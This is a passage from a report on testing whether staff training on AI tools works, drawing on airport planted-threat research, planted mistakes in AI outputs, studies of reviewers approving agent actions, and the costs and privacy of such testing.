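| Checking answers | Planted wrong answers that people corrected or flagged | Planted wrong answers that people received | Log of planted tests |
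| Trusting correct answers | Correct answers that people flagged as wrong | Correct answers in a random sample | Log of the AI tool |
| Refusing dangerous actions | Planted dangerous requests that people refused | Planted dangerous requests that people saw | Log of the agent |
| Limiting what agents can reach | Agents that can read outside mail, open confidential files and send messages | All agents | Administrator's settings |
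| Reporting mistakes | Mistakes that the person who made them reported | All mistakes the employer learns of | Incident records |
| Reporting quickly | Median time from mistake to report | Not needed | Incident records |

The first row counts everyone in the group, not just people who used an AI tool that month. A course might scare some people into using a chatbot on their own phones, where the filter can't detect it. Counting only the remaining users could then make the course look more effective than it was. The employer should also check whether trained staff use the approved tool less than staff still waiting for the course, since that may mean they have switched to other tools.

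An employee who deletes the account number to get past the filter and pastes the rest of the ticket would count as a success. To find such cases, someone who doesn't know who took the course could read a random sample of prompts from both groups, with names removed.

A high refusal rate on approval prompts isn't a good result in itself, because most requests from agents are harmless. The planted request must also be one that a careful person could recognise as dangerous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists 31 reports in which the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A routine-looking command can run a harmful script, so approving it isn't necessarily careless.

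The reporting rate is the weakest measure, because the employer never learns of some mistakes. If reports rise after a course, staff may be reporting more of their mistakes or making more of them. The filter's log helps to show which, since it doesn't depend on people coming forward.

An employer can count every agent, so finding the number with too much access takes no statistics. Even a firm with 30 staff can use this measure.

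### What airports learned from planted threats

A planted test is a harmless test case that an employer places in ordinary work to see how people handle it. Airports have the most experience with them. Real bombs almost never appear in the X-ray images of bags that security officers check, and people are worse at finding things that are rare. Many airports therefore use software that inserts pre-recorded images of bombs, guns and knives into 1% to 4% of the bags on the screen. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether it was planted. If it was, the officer examines the bag again without it. In the European Union, officers who catch too few planted threats must take extra training.

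The largest study, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 officers at a European airport saw over four years. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and officers caught these 79% of the time. Officers who did better on planted images also caught more of the real items, with nearly 50% higher odds of catching one for each standard deviation increase in score. Planted tests can therefore show how people perform on real cases, although the study didn't test whether planted images make officers better at their job.

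The scores were a much poorer guide to individual officers than to groups. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences in skill rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7 is enough to compare groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score has consequences for an individual. In the first half-year, it took 93 planted images per officer to reach 0.7 and 357 to reach 0.9. In the last half-year, it took 189 and 728, and no officer had seen that many.

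An office worker might get one planted test a month, or six in half a year. A standard formula, which matched the airport's data well, shows how reliability changes with the number of tests:

new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the old reliability and k is the new number of tests divided by the old number. Cutting the tests from 93 to six makes k 0.065 and lowers the reliability from 0.7 to 0.13. If office workers differ from one another about as much as airport officers do, 87% of the variation in their scores would be due to luck. An employer that sent its lowest scorers back for training would mostly be picking unlucky people. But six tests each are plenty for comparing two groups of 3,000.

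Tests that are too easy reveal little about individual skill. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) compared officers' scores on odd and even days. For cabin bags, where officers caught nearly all the planted threats, the correlation was only 0.33 even after seven months. For checked bags, where the images were harder and better controlled, it was 0.70 after one month. Some cabin officers also raised an alarm on 19% of bags without a planted threat, while others raised none. Planted tests of AI tools should therefore count false alarms too, as the phishing quizzes did.

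Unrealistic tests are another problem. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 officers to rate 600 planted images. The officers found 34% unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. Only 8% looked unrealistic when the software had placed the threat inside a bag, compared with 65% when it lay among loose items in a tray. Officers' scores on planted images therefore probably overstate how many real threats they would catch. The scores also rose over the four years at Buser's airport, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether officers had improved or had learned to recognise the images. A test of AI users would have the same problems if a planted wrong answer contained an absurd date or if half the office had already seen it.

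Finally, someone has to use the test results. GAO found that some American airports had not sent in their results for planted images, partly because of incompatible software, and that officials did not systematically look for national trends to improve training.

### Planting mistakes in an AI tool's work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted mistake that passed the automatic checks. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 planted mistakes. When they missed one, they still rated their confidence at least four out of five 79% of the time, so asking staff whether they check carefully cannot replace a test.

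They fixed 28% of these mistakes in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after seeing how they had done. Feedback may have helped, but everyone got it, so practice could explain the improvement just as well.

The results also suggest that alertness fades quickly. People caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a task where the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a flawless task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people. Overall, people caught about 40% of the hidden mistakes whether or not they had already seen a visible failure, so the difference may be partly chance. If it is real, seeing a failure makes people more alert only for the next task, which is a reason to put prompts at the point of use instead of relying on a reminder every four months.

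An employer could copy the airport's method. If it planted a mistake in one of every 50 answers that staff receive from an internal AI tool, an employee who reads five answers a day would get about two planted mistakes a month. The software must reveal the mistake and supply the correct answer as soon as the employee accepts the altered one, before anything reaches a client. Airport officers sometimes assume that a bag is safe once the software reports that it contained no planted threat, and staff might likewise relax after each test. The message that reveals a planted mistake should therefore add that the tool also makes real ones.

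Most organisations already have good material for these tests in their own past near misses. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies that use AI agents, recommends replaying these as well as inventing failures. People with plenty of time first establish the correct verdict on each case. The employer then compares those verdicts with the ones staff reach under their normal workload, to see how many failures staff miss and which ones.

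Planted tests would also give better evidence of human oversight than a checklist. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts the two approaches for the EU AI Act. A checklist might cover whether overseers know that people tend to trust AI too much, while a test would measure whether they notice a system's mistakes when monitoring it for a set time.

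In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose that a reviewer who misses a planted error should take a break, change tasks or retrain. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may start focusing on scoring well on the measure. A break does little harm even if the reviewer was unlucky, but retraining someone over one or two missed errors is harder to justify.

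*Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people who review code written by AI agents, suggests a way to test reviewers without planting errors. Among reviewers whose approval rate had changed noticeably over time, the rate had risen for 65% and fallen for 35%. The study recommends rechecking long unbroken runs of approvals by the same person. A long run could also mean that the agent is good, so it is a reason to check the work but doesn't show that the reviewer was careless.

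### What testing costs, and whether staff will accept it

The time staff spend on a course is only part of its cost. Brunken and colleagues followed a European company with more than 30,000 employees for five months while it chose and bought phishing simulations and a security course. Before the launch, staff had spent an estimated 1,794.5 hours on the project, worth about €54,000. The work involved seventeen groups, including the mail administrators and the legal department. The company had abandoned an earlier attempt because a trial with about 500 people produced about 500 mistaken reports a month, more than the help desk could handle.

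Brunken and colleagues conclude that simulations are not the cheap and quick solution that buyers expect. For a company this big, however, the preparation came to less than four minutes, or €2, per employee. Preparation is a much larger burden per employee for small firms. A firm with 300 staff that had to do even a tenth of that work would spend 36 minutes per employee on preparation alone.

Lost trust is harder to measure. Some people at the company objected to "attacking" their colleagues, and the team stopped using lures such as promised bonuses. Some employees suspected that the security department was reading their calendars to choose emails for them. The Icelandic study cites research in which badly run simulations annoyed staff, caused stress and made people less confident that they could spot a threat. Lain and colleagues question whether the unclear benefits of simulations justify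 the friction and mistrust they cause.

Tests of AI tools could damage trust more than phishing tests do, because a prompt reveals more than a click. People ask chatbots about their health, their managers and their next job. The employer should store counts instead of text wherever it can, and delete the samples it reads as soon as it has classified them. In Lain and colleagues' 15-month phishing trial, the company protected privacy by not recording whether the passwords people typed were genuine. The trial may therefore have counted some people who deliberately entered nonsense, but the comparison between random groups still worked.

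In Germany, the works council has a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff. Consulting it needn't take long. At the company that Brunken and colleagues studied, the works council spent five hours on the project and the data protection team 13, out of nearly 1,800 hours in total. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, a committee of trusted staff reviewed, changed and approved every test email before it went out. A similar committee could review planted mistakes.

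Employers can answer most of these objections by announcing the programme, reporting results only by group and promising not to punish anyone for failing a test. People behave better when they know someone is checking, but trained staff and those still waiting for training get the same announcement, so the comparison remains fair. The airport officers in Buser's study also knew about the planted images, and their scores still predicted who would catch a real item. Reporting by group loses little information, because individual scores would mostly reflect luck. Each group should be large enough, perhaps 50 people, that nobody can guess who failed.

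The stern warning in the Swiss trial halved repeat failures, so an employer that promises not to punish people may lose some of that effect. But employers often learn of a mistake with an AI tool only if the person who made it comes forward, so honest reports are probably worth more than the extra caution. The promise should cover planted tests and mistakes that people report themselves. It needn't cover someone who uses a personal account to get round a block, because that person already knows the rule.
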